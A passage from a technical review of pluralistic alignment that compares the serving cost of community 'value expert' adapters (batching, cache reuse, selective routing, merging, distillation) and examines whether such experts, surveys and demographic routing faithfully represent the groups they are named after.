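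The storage column lists 7.48 billion parameters for MOD, fewer than for HoE, which is possible only if the three experts are adapters on one shared model. But elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues write that MOD needs three separate 7-billion-parameter models, which would total about 20 billion. They also argue that adapters are impractical for MOD because using adapters would prevent it from combining models of different designs. That limit wouldn't affect a developer whose experts all start from Llama-2-7B, who could use adapters to store MOD's experts in about as little space as HoE's. The running time would still be about three times that of one model.

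Training also takes computation, but only once, before the system answers any questions. HoE's routers took about 6 hours to train on four A100 processors, and training the three single-objective models from scratch would add about 126 hours. Rewards-in-Context took about 91 hours, so HoE is faster to train only if suitable models already exist. HoE is also slightly slower to run, so its advantage over Rewards-in-Context has to come from better answers or from the ability to add objectives without retraining.

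### Many users at once

Sun and colleagues' timings are for one user with a server to themselves. On a busy server that processes many users' tokens together, arithmetic is a tighter limit than memory, and total work matters more than the length of individual steps. In the 70-billion example, a group of processors that performs 400 trillion operations per second could complete at most seven plain answers or two Overton answers per second, and real servers complete fewer. For an operator buying enough hardware for the busiest hour, the 3.6-fold increase in work is therefore a better guide than the 7% increase in the time for one answer.

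The effect of a heavy load is harder to predict for adapter systems. Starting a small operation takes about as long for 50 users as for one, so CuMA's overhead per user might fall. But the users in a batch will need different adapters, and the software has to sort their tokens at every adapted layer. Sun and colleagues' measurements at a batch size of 1 don't show which effect would be larger.

Averaging expert weights can require much more memory or make users wait when their preferences differ, although it appears to add no overhead in Li and colleagues' table. As Li and colleagues point out, the system has to expand the adapters to full size before it averages them. Twenty users with different preferences would need 20 complete versions of the model, about 270 gigabytes for Llama-2-7B, or would have to take turns. HoE can serve them all from one copy of the base model, since only the mixture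 of small adapters changes.

Li and colleagues run HoE on two A100 processors with S-LoRA, a system for serving many adapters at once. They report that this setup is two to three times as fast as the standard way of serving adapters in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. They don't give the number of simultaneous users or the length of the answers with this figure, so it can't be converted into a cost per answer.

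## How can the cost be cut, and what is lost?

Developers can avoid most of the extra cost of value experts, but the largest savings require giving up separate experts. They can serve all the experts from one base model, call them only for questions that involve values, merge their weights, or train a single model to imitate the group.

### Serving many adapters from one base model

Sharing one base model cuts the memory for six community models from 84 gigabytes to 14, plus the adapters. An adapter is 0.1% to 1% of the size of the base model, according to Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) in *Punica*, so six would add 0.08 to 0.84 gigabytes. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) points out that each new community adds only an adapter to the total, so the saving grows with the number of communities. A hundred communities with adapters of the larger size would need 28 gigabytes,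 compared with 1,400 for a hundred full copies.

Sharing memory saves time only if the server processes the experts' tokens in one batch, so that it fetches the weights once for all of them. Chen, Ye and colleagues found that going from one request to 32 raised the time per step only from 11 to 13 milliseconds for short texts, and from 17 to 34 for longer ones. But ordinary batching requires all requests to use the same weights, so if a developer merges each adapter into its own copy of the model, questions for different communities can't share a batch.

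Punica keeps the adapters separate while the model runs. In each layer, the server multiplies the whole batch by the base matrix W in one large operation. It then groups the requests by adapter and adds each group's much smaller update BA. Punica achieved 12 times the throughput of the serving systems of its time and added 2 milliseconds per token. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) batches requests in the same way, but stores the adapters in the computer's main memory and copies to the graphics card only those that the current batch needs. One card can serve thousands of adapters, with up to four times the throughput of the basic adapter support that vLLM had in 2023.

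This is useful for a pool of community models, because all six receive the same question at once. In the earlier example, the six experts took 4.2 seconds to write their comments in turn on one processor, and 0.7 seconds on six. If one processor ran all six as a single batch, each step would take about 5 milliseconds plus the 2 that Punica adds, so all the comments would be ready in about a second. MOD's experts could also predict each token together if they were adapters on one model. Batching reduces memory traffic but not arithmetic, so on a busy server an Overton answer would still take 3.6 times as many operations as a plain one.

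Batching also becomes less efficient as the number of different adapters grows. In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the batch at 256 requests and raised the number of adapters in use from 8 to 128. The time per step for Mistral-7B rose from 36 to 80 milliseconds. They attribute this mainly to vLLM reserving enough work units for the full batch for every adapter. An adapter with ten requests needs one unit but gets 16, and the other 15 start and stop without doing any work. Reserving only as many units per adapter as the busiest one needs reduced the time spent on adapters by 29%. The slowdown would be negligible for a pool of six communities but significant for a service with an adapter for every town or congregation.

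Memory is the other limit at that scale. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) explains that adapters usually sit on the graphics card beside the base weights and the cache, so every adapter leaves less room for users' conversations. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) lists several responses, including Chameleon, which keeps adapters on the card to avoid reloading them, and dLoRA, which moves requests and adapters between servers.

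Apart from rounding, none of these techniques changes what an expert writes, so the answer distributions stay the same. A developer can add a community by training one adapter and copying it to the server. The engineers tested speed but didn't test values, which isn't necessary for this kind of saving.

LoRazor's other technique does change the answers, because it switches an adapter off partway through a text and lets the base model finish. Together with the better sizing of work, this raised the number of requests completed per second by up to three times, while accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points on average. On a set of medical exam questions, Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.6 points when the adapter was dropped after one token. The losses were larger in mathematics and science. When Mistral wrote database queries, keeping the adapter for two tokens was worse than dropping it before the first,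 apparently because the adapter began queries that the base model couldn't complete.

A community model could fail in a similar way. Its adapter might open with "her refusal must stand", and the base model would then supply its own reasons. LoRazor can also learn when to switch an adapter off, but it learns this from examples where the adapted model reached a correct answer and the base model a wrong one. A community's comment on a transfusion has no correct answer, so developers would need another measure, such as whether members of the community still recognise the comment as theirs.

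### Reusing text that the system has already read

Servers can also keep the cache from a prompt and reuse it when another request begins with the same text. This gives the same result as recomputing if the model and its weights are the same. In Modular Pluralism's distributional mode, the server would then process the question once instead of six times, provided the question comes before the comment in the prompt. In the earlier example, this saves 70 trillion of 232 trillion operations, reducing the total from 16 times that of a plain one-token answer to about 11 times.

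Steerable mode could use 35 trillion fewer operations, and no more than Overton mode, if the main model chose a comment and continued from the same context instead of starting a new prompt with only that comment. But the other five comments would remain in the context, which might shift the answer away from the perspective the user named.

Reuse between adapters is harder because each adapter may change the cached keys and values. By default, vLLM therefore keeps a separate cache for each adapter, so six community models process the user's question six times. For a 100-token question, the five repetitions take only 7 trillion of Overton mode's 203 trillion operations. With a 2,000-token document and a 1,000-token reply, they take 140 trillion, and removing them would reduce Overton mode's computation from 1.7 to 1.4 times that of a plain answer.

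Activated LoRA removes this repetition by training each adapter to act only on text that follows an activation sequence. Everything before the sequence passes through the unmodified base model, so all the adapters can use the same cache for it. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (Li, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes an implementation in vLLM. With a 65,000-token prompt and an adapter that wrote 16 tokens, the adapter's step ran up to 58 times faster than with ordinary LoRA. The gain would be much smaller for a 150-token comment on a short question.

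One of their tests has almost the same structure as a pluralistic system. A base model writes a response, five adapters comment on it in parallel, and the base model reads everything and answers again. With ordinary adapters, requests piled up and the final call waited much longer in the queue than with activated ones. However, the adapters' weights were random, because the researchers were measuring only speed. They also cite earlier work in which activated adapters did slightly worse than ordinary ones on more complex tasks, including those that require several tokens of output, as a community's comment does. Existing community models would need retraining as activated adapters.

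The base model also can't reuse the cache built while an adapter was active, so it has to process the adapter's comments again, which is the largest cost in Modular Pluralism. If the main model is a different, larger model, as it usually is, it can't use any of the experts' caches.

*LRAgent* (Jeon, Ha and Kim, 2026) uses ordinary adapters and approximates the cache. It splits the cache into a part from the base weights, which all the adapters share, and a small part from each adapter, which it stores in compressed form. For three adapters that planned, acted and reviewed in a question-answering system, the base parts were nearly the same (a cosine similarity of 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B, where 1 means the same direction). The adapters' own parts were small but almost unrelated, with a similarity of 0.05. Sharing the whole cache, including the adapters' parts, reduced average accuracy by up to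 5.3 points. Sharing only the base part reduced it by at most 0.7 points and shrank the cache to nearly a third of its size.

That version saves memory but little computation, since each adapter still processes the text. A faster version also shares the compressed part, and raised throughput by up to 2.5 times with a loss of at most 1.5 points. It requires all the adapters to use the same matrix A and differ only in B. A developer could add a community by training a new B, but nobody has shown that an A learned from the existing communities would suit one with quite different concerns.

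The similarities suggest that sharing a cache could erase differences in values. Only a small part of the cache distinguishes one adapter from another, and an approximation that looks accurate overall can still lose that part. Jeon and colleagues tested only questions with correct answers. Before relying on a shared cache, a developer should check that the community models' answer probabilities still differ as much as they did without it.

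### Calling the experts only for value-laden questions

Most questions to a chatbot don't need six communities' opinions. Suppose a classifier examines every question at a cost of s, measured in plain answers. It sends a share f to the experts, where an answer costs c, and the main model answers the rest alone. The average cost is

s + (1 − f) × 1 + f × c = 1 + s + f(c − 1).

With s = 0.02, f = 0.1 and Overton mode's c = 3.6, the formula gives 1.28, so the average extra cost falls from 260% to 28%. This assumes that contested questions are about as long as others. Users whose questions go to the experts still wait as long as before, and the operator must also keep the experts in memory or be ready to load them.

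A classifier's mistakes affect f. Suppose 10% of questions are value-laden, and the classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the others. Then f is 0.09 + 0.045 = 0.135 and the cost is 1.37. A third of the questions sent to the experts didn't need them, and one value-laden question in ten gets the main model's default answer, which reflects whatever averaging its training produced. A more cautious setting might catch 99% but also flag 20% of the ordinary questions, which would raise the cost to 1.75. A missed question costs the operator less than one sent to the experts, so a developer who looks only at cost will tend to accept too many misses.

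The missed questions probably also affect some groups more than others. Most people would see a request for a chicken recipe as a practical matter, but some vegetarians would not. A classifier trained on what the majority finds controversial will miss questions that only a minority finds controversial. Adding a community's adapter to the pool doesn't require retraining the other experts, but the classifier may still need new examples of what that community disputes.

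Developers can train a model to decide when to call another model, with an explicit penalty for cost. *PyroDash* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematics, where a small model starts each answer and can hand it to a large one at most once per question. An extra token in the small model's vocabulary means "hand over". When the small model produces this token, the software stops it and sends the question and the partial solution to the large model, which finishes the answer. The large model needs no retraining, and the system doesn't need access to its probabilities, so the method works with proprietary models.

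After two preparatory stages, which teach the small model what the new token means and when to try it, reinforcement learning maximises the average of

accuracy − λ × cost,

where accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the cost is relative to using the large model alone. Suppose handing over would raise the chance of a correct answer from 0.5 to 0.7 and the relative cost from 0.05 to 0.65. With λ = 0.05, the gain of 0.2 exceeds the penalty of 0.03, so the small model should hand over. With λ = 0.6, the penalty is 0.36 and it should continue alone.

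On five sets of mathematics problems, the large model alone averaged 57.7%. PyroDash with λ = 0.05 reached 64.0% at 20% lower cost. With λ = 0.6 it reached 54.6%, and the bill fell from $49.36 to $1.78. At that setting the small model called the large one on only about one problem in 80, so the large model cannot have contributed much to the score. Most of the saving came from a small model that was nearly as accurate on these problems, either from the start or after training.

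Deciding during the answer whether to call the experts would suit value questions, because some seem factual until the answer reaches a contested point, as when a question about transfusion law leads to what a doctor ought to do. PyroDash's reward is harder to transfer, because it depends on checking each answer against a reference, and a value-laden question has none. Using average user satisfaction instead would bring back the problem that the experts were meant to solve. Suppose the experts' comments make an answer better by 0.3 for 20% of users and make no difference to the rest. With λ = 0.05, the extra cost of 2.6 plain answers carries a penalty of 0.13, which is more than the average gain of 0.06, so the system learns not to call the experts. If the reward instead counted the gain to the worst-served group, as MaxMin-RLHF does, the gain of 0.3 would exceed the penalty.

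Selective calling leaves the experts' distributions intact when the system calls them. Lyu and colleagues tested only mathematics, so there is no evidence yet that a model can learn to recognise when values start to matter.

### Merging the experts into one set of weights

Merging removes the running cost of the experts altogether. Two methods from 2023, rewarded soups and personalized soups, train a separate model for each reward or preference from the same starting point and then average the weights:

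θ = Σ wᵢθᵢ.

The result is one ordinary model that costs the same to run as any one of the models that were averaged. A developer can change the balance by averaging again with different wᵢ, without any training.

For two models that give opposite answers, averaging the weights can have the same effect as multiplying their probabilities. In the simplest case, the log-odds of an answer are a linear function of the weights, so averaging the weights averages the log-odds. For the two opposed communities in the discussion of MOD, the merged model would then output "yes" 23% of the time, as the product does, instead of the correct 45.5%. The layers of a real network interact, so the log-odds aren't linear in all the weights, but nothing in the procedure makes the merged model match the population's distribution.

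Opposed changes can also cancel out when experts are merged. If one community's training moved a weight by +0.2 and another's moved it by −0.2, the merged model has the original weight. If this happened to every weight, the merged model would be identical to the one the developer started with.

Newer merging methods try to avoid such cancellation, but they may be worse for minorities. DARE-TIES randomly drops some of each model's changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. For each weight, it then finds the direction with the larger total change and ignores the models that moved the other way. Suppose three community models changed a weight by +0.3, +0.2 and −0.4. The positive changes add up to 0.5, so the method discards the −0.4 and averages the other two to get 0.25, whereas a plain average would give 0.03. Discarding the negative change makes sense when it is noise from training on a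 different task, but it can also remove what distinguishes the third community from the other two.

Evidence from general skills is mixed. In *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems*, Feng, Panaganti and colleagues (2026) used DARE-TIES to merge three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, each fine-tuned on a different domain. They report that the merged model scored above the three models' average on nine of 15 tasks. It gained 11 points on questions about scientific papers and lost 6 on a set of mathematics problems.

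MOD, PAD and HoE all did better than averaged weights in tests that combined helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, the tests closest to values. Those objectives only sometimes conflict, and no test here merged models trained for opposed communities.

Adding a community is easy, since the developer trains one more model and repeats the merge, but it changes the answers everyone gets. With equal weights, going from six communities to seven reduces each existing community's share of the merge from 17% to 14%. The merged model has no separate experts to select, so a user who wants one perspective needs either a different merge, which requires another full set of weights in memory, or a model that still responds well to a prompt naming that perspective.

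### Training one model to imitate the group

Distillation trains a single model on text generated by a more expensive system. Feng, Panaganti and colleagues use it to reduce the cost of having several models work together.

Their procedure alternates between two steps. First, several models answer a set of questions together, using one of four methods: a trained router picks one model, the models revise their answers after reading each other's, the system averages their next-token probabilities, or DARE-TIES merges their weights. Then each model trains separately on the group's answers. The researchers run three rounds and keep the version that does best on a separate set of questions. A developer can then run just one of the models.

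In one variant, each model trains on an equal mix of the group's answers, the best single model's answers and its own answers, partly to preserve its specialisation. This variant did 4.7% better on average than training on the group's answers alone.

Across all settings, individual models improved by 8.0% on average and the groups by 14.9%. One model doesn't necessarily keep everything the group could do. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the three specialised models averaged 38.5 at the start, and discussion raised the group's score to 45.9. After three rounds of training on the group's answers, the individual models averaged 42.2. A single model therefore gained about half as much as the original discussion had, using one model instead of three and no repeated revisions. On many other tasks, discussion had made the initial answers worse, and the trained models did better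 than the original group.

None of the 15 tasks tests pluralism. They cover general knowledge, reasoning, science, safety and following instructions, and nearly all have correct answers. BLEnD comes closest, with questions about everyday life in different cultures. With merging as the group method, the individual models' average score on BLEnD rose from 72.2 to about 79. But BLEnD tests knowledge about cultures, such as what people eat or celebrate, which a model can have without representing disagreement within a culture.

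The published scores also suggest that training on the router's answers makes the models more alike. Before this training, the three specialised models' scores on BIG-Bench Hard had a standard deviation of 7.1 points. Afterwards it was 0.4, or 0.5 with the variant meant to preserve specialisation. Similar scores don't prove similar answers, but Feng, Panaganti and colleagues warn that a shared teacher may reduce diversity. That would be a small drawback for mathematics but a larger one for community models, which are useful because they differ.

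Distillation could in principle preserve a spread of opinion, such as the 60%, 30% and 10% of the transfusion example, but the details of sampling matter a great deal. The researchers generate text at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens more likely, and with a top-p of 0.9, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 90%. These are ordinary settings for good answers. Suppose a single token expresses each view, and every model learns the sampled shares perfectly:

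| Round | Her decision is final (%) | Respect it after a check (%) | Treat her regardless (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 1 | 73 | 27 | 0 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 88 | 12 | 0 |

The smallest group disappears in the first round because the other two views make up more than 90% after the temperature adjustment. A developer can avoid this by sampling at a temperature of 1 without a cut-off, or by training directly on the group's probabilities. But if the models discuss a question until they agree, the training texts contain only one view, however those texts are sampled.

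Overton pluralism is probably a better fit for distillation, since each training text can contain several views. A developer could have Modular Pluralism answer 10,000 contested questions and train the main model on the results. Generating the answers would take as much compute as 36,000 plain answers. Training takes roughly three times as many operations per token as reading, so one pass would add the equivalent of about 30,000 more. Each later answer would save the compute of 2.6 plain answers, so the developer would recover the compute after about 25,000 contested questions. The trained model would also inherit Modular Pluralism's defects, including its tendency to leave out about half of the comments.

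Adding a community is harder with this remedy than with the other three, because the developer has to train an expert, generate new group answers and train the main model again. The loop trains the community models on each other's answers. Keeping the original models unchanged instead would at least ensure that each new set of texts starts from experts that still differ.

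## Whose values do the experts carry?

Developers name a value expert after a group of people, but train it on texts, survey answers or another model's predictions about the group. If these sources misrepresent the group, better routing and weighting can't correct the error, and the user gets a wrong answer presented as the group's view.

### Texts as stand-ins for people

Modular Pluralism uses news articles and Reddit posts to represent the American left, centre and right. Journalists write the articles, and people who choose to argue about politics online write the posts. Neither group is representative of voters with the same leaning, most of whom publish nothing. Wu and Bodhwani note that an online community may reflect self-selection and that engagement isn't necessarily endorsement. Such texts show what people argue about, but not how many hold each view.

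The continental models learn from descriptions of customs. A description of how families in a country arrange marriages doesn't show what share of them follow the custom or resent it, so a model can learn the country's dominant norm and miss the disagreement about it. Ethos uses roles, which have a different weakness. According to Wu and Bodhwani, a role may reflect the duties of a position rather than the preferences of the person who holds it. A "Public Health Steward" argues as the job requires, regardless of what actual health officials believe.

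The political texts seem to carry some relevant information. With aligned LLaMA2-13B as the main model, Feng and colleagues found that the full method raised accuracy by 9 points when the named group was a political party but did not raise it when the group was racial. With ChatGPT, the gain was 8.3 points for parties and 1.3 for religious groups. However, these scores measure the whole system, and the main model also contains a good deal of information about American parties.

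In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) objects that Modular Pluralism treats each community model as a good representation of its population, which he calls "a strong and difficult-to-test assumption". For large groups, developers could test part of this assumption with surveys, for example by asking the left-leaning model alone the survey questions and comparing its answers with those of left-leaning respondents. This would check the model's multiple-choice answers, but not the comments it writes. Many small communities have no such survey.

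### Training on measured opinions

Jo's alternative is to train a single model on the answers people actually gave. His main dataset is OpinionQA, which has 1,506 questions. On one of them, about how much priority to give education spending, 53.8% of respondents chose "a top priority", 34.0% "important", 8.2% "lower", and 3.9% said it should not be done. For each question, training minimises the cross-entropy

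L = −Σ P(v) log Q(v),

where P(v) is the share of people who chose option v and Q(v) is the model's probability for it. The loss is lowest when the two distributions match. For the transfusion question, with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, a model that reproduces them has a loss of 0.90 with natural logarithms. A model that gives 90%, 9% and 1% has a loss of 1.25, even though it ranks the answers correctly.

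Jo trained Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on 70% of the questions. He measured the results by Wasserstein distance, which is the same as the earth mover's distance used to test CuMA. On questions left out of training, the mean distance was 0.22 for the original model and 0.13 for the trained one. Changing only the temperature reduced the distance to 0.17, so more than half of the improvement was possible without teaching the model anything about particular opinions.

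In a test with eight topics, training on one topic improved results on another in almost every pairing. Training on questions about politics or COVID was especially useful for questions about trust in institutions. Open-ended questions were harder. One test used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, which asks people to name, for example, something they read besides books. The total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move to match the real answers, fell only from about 0.74 to 0.67 with training.

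The training also had side effects. After learning from OpinionQA, the model did worse on a general knowledge test. After learning from *Family Feud*, it did better on that test but left about a third of its short stories unfinished and told jokes without punchlines.

Jo's workshop paper doesn't compare the method with Modular Pluralism, so it's unclear which predicts opinion better. The trained model also learns only the overall distribution of American opinion, and matching that closely doesn't show that the model represents any particular group. Survey data are still a sounder basis than Reddit posts for claims about how common a view is, because survey researchers record whom they asked and how, but the data don't supply the arguments that an Overton answer needs. A developer could use both by training an expert on a community's texts and correcting it against the community's survey answers.

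### Errors that a total hides

Suppose a minority makes up 5% of a population, and 80% of its members support some policy, but the model puts their support at 40%. The model is right about everyone else, 60% of whom support it. The true total is

0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.61,

and the model's total is

0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.59.

An error of 0.4 for the minority changes the total by 0.02. With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon distance is about 0.02 for the whole population and 0.35 for the minority.

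A developer who compares models by total error could choose the wrong one. A second model that is exactly right about the minority but overstates the majority's support by 0.03 has a total error of 0.0285, so it looks worse than the first. Separate scores for each group would show that the first model has reversed the minority's position.

Similarly, Modular Pluralism made unaligned LLaMA2-13B worse at predicting opinion in Nigeria, even though the average distance across countries fell from 0.329 to 0.274. A developer who saw only the average would have called this an improvement for everyone.

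Scores for each group can still hide a minority within the group. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, a subgroup splits 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model leaves out a view that one member in ten holds.

Per-group tests also need enough people. In a survey of 1,000, a 5% minority supplies about 50 respondents, so an estimated proportion near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.14. A sample that size is large enough to detect an error of 0.4, but not one of 0.05. Developers can reduce the uncertainty by borrowing information from groups they assume are similar, but that assumption may itself be disputed for a distinctive minority.

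### Routing by demographic profile

CuMA selects adapters partly by a user's age, country and religion, and it lost little accuracy on combinations of attributes missing from its training. A deployed router will often have less information, since many people don't want to tell a company their religion or politics. If the system infers these from a name or a style of writing, it will sometimes be wrong, and the user may never learn why the answer leaned a certain way.

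Even a complete profile may say little about an individual. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, converted the World Values Survey answers of 93,279 people into short statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". They gave a model some information about one person and asked it to pick that person's statements on 39 other questions. The coarse version of the test asks only which side the person takes, while the fine version also asks how strongly. The results were:

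| Method | Coarse answers (accuracy, %) | Fine answers (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no information | 54.8 | 33.1 |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's statements | 63.5 | 35.6 |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0 | 48.7 |
| Most common answer among the most similar people | 73.7 | 59.5 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that demographics can't replace a description of someone's own values. In the coarse test, 50 statements about a person's values helped GPT-4o as much as the whole demographic profile did, and adding the profile to the statements didn't significantly improve its results. But in the fine test, the profile helped more than 200 statements did. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, also did worse in every condition than a baseline that gives everyone the world's most common answer, so its scores are weak evidence of how useful either kind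 of information is.

The last row is more convincing. That method found the people whose other answers best matched the person's and took their majority view, which beat the worldwide majority by 9 to 11 points. What people have said about their values therefore helps predict their other views. None of the statistical methods used demographics alone, so we can't tell how close a demographic profile would have come. Still, a router could use people's answers to a few questions about values instead of their demographics, which would also make it easier for them to correct a mistake.

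People in the same demographic group often disagree. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender. They measured agreement about toxicity within six groups (women, men, liberals, conservatives, and White and Black participants) using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants.

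Routing can turn small differences between groups into stereotypes. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another support a proposal. If each group's expert always gives its majority view, the two groups appear completely opposed, although they differ by only 10 points. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend testing the model on questions where groups barely differ, to see whether it produces a false disagreement.

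Most people also belong to several groups. A population of 100 might have 50 women and 30 rural residents, 20 of whom are women. A pool with one expert for women and one for rural residents would count the rural women twice and leave out the 40 urban men. The weighted average that Modular Pluralism uses for distributional pluralism is valid only if the groups don't overlap and together include everyone. Splitting the population into separate cells, such as rural women and urban men, fixes this but leaves less data per cell with each added attribute. Six attributes with four values each make 4,096 cells, so even 93,279 respondents would average only about 23 per cell.

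### What separate experts make possible

A single model trained on survey data can also misrepresent groups, and its errors are harder to trace. With a pool of community models, a developer can read each model's comment, see which one misstates a position, and retrain or replace that adapter without changing the others. In the transfusion case, a religious community might find that its expert reaches the right conclusion for the wrong reasons, which no survey score would reveal. This is a strong argument for explicit experts, but it doesn't apply equally to every design. CuMA's adapters don't belong to named communities, so no community can identify one as its own and point out where it misrepresents them.

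Inspection also helps only with experts that exist. Wu and Bodhwani point out that no later weighting can restore a group missing from the pool.

Researchers selected the texts for Modular Pluralism, while other language models wrote the training texts for Cultural Palette and the roles for Ethos. A community could instead build its own expert, choosing the texts, checking the comments and withdrawing the expert if it no longer approves. This would be a considerable improvement, but someone would have to decide who speaks for the community. If its leaders choose the texts, the expert may leave out the views of members who disagree with them.

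Asking a community's members to write down their principles probably isn't enough to capture their values. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model score business proposals as nine individual professionals did. When they edited the model using a professional's background, adding that person's stated criteria made the model's scores match less well for seven of the nine. In a separate test, using examples of each person's actual scores gave a better match than a plain prompt for all nine. The professionals described their criteria only after scoring, so they may have rationalised their decisions. Business proposals are also quite different from moral questions, but the results suggest that a community should supply judgments on real cases as well as a statement of what it believes.

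### Who admits an expert?

Hateful communities may want representation too. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this and ask developers to make sure community models aren't "specially engineered for malicious purposes". This test is too narrow, because a model trained sincerely on a hateful forum would pass it. A rule about what an expert writes, such as a ban on calls for violence, would catch such a model whatever its maker intended.

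*Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI to human aspirations, goes much further. It would put a non-negotiable floor before any representation of preferences, and accepts that this would exclude "a vast array of actual human preferences". It argues that some values produce failed states, extreme inequality or political dysfunction. Its examples of values that developers could teach an AI but shouldn't include those of a Silicon Valley techno-optimist, a degrowth environmentalist and a devout religious traditionalist. These are not fringe groups, and a pool of experts that excluded their values would represent few of the disagreements that pluralistic alignment is meant to address. The objection is stronger against using an expert to determine what the system does than against using it to explain a view in an Overton answer.

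Sorensen and colleagues left the limits of customisation open for debate in 2024, and for now the developer usually sets them. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that commercial deployment rewards a single consistent set of responses, so disagreement tends to disappear unless institutions explicitly commit to preserving it. Running costs add to this pressure, because an expert for a small community needs as much computation per comment as one for a large community but serves fewer people. A useful commitment would be to publish the list of experts, their sources and their weights, and to give communities a way to challenge them.

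### Does inclusion make a model less safe?

Ali and colleagues conclude that including more views improved safety. They fine-tuned seven models on toxicity ratings, handling disagreement among raters in five ways. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.158 for taking the majority vote and 0.039 for using only responses on which all raters agreed.

However, averaging the ratings, a practice pluralists usually criticise, reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping every rating. Its gain over majority voting was about 85% of the gain from keeping every rating. The results therefore support using minority ratings, but they don't show that disagreement has to be preserved in the training data. Full consensus may also have done poorly because it left too little data, since raters disagreed about some 85% of the responses.

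Separate models for each group came closer to a trade-off. Models trained on men's ratings produced slightly more toxic text than those trained on women's, by 0.035, and models trained on conservatives' ratings scored 0.049 lower on emotional awareness than those trained on liberals'. But GPT-4o-mini scored the text, and the study itself found that groups judge toxicity and emotional awareness differently. We can't tell from one judge's scores whether the men's model is less safe overall or only by a standard closer to the women's. All the prompts were about gender, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of harm.

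### Setting the weights

An expert's weight determines how much it affects a predicted distribution. When all experts have equal weights, each group's influence depends on how developers divide the groups, even though the weighting looks neutral. Modular Pluralism's default pool has two models each for the left, centre and right, so each group has a third of the weight. Adding another right-leaning news model would raise the right's share to about 43% without any change in public opinion. Wu and Bodhwani describe this as a general weakness of equal weights.

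Population shares avoid the problem, but someone still has to define the population. Feng and colleagues suggest using the proportions of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents in the United States. Those proportions would suit a forecast about registered voters, but they leave out residents who can't vote or haven't registered, some of whom depend heavily on the policies in question.

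Weighting each expert by its community's share of the population can be right for a forecast but wrong for advice. If a hospital asks how to treat patients who refuse transfusions, the small religious community that refuses them has far more at stake than its share of the population suggests. A developer could reasonably give that community's expert a weight of 0.05 when the system predicts the results of a national survey and a much higher weight when it drafts the hospital's policy, as long as the hospital knows the weights.
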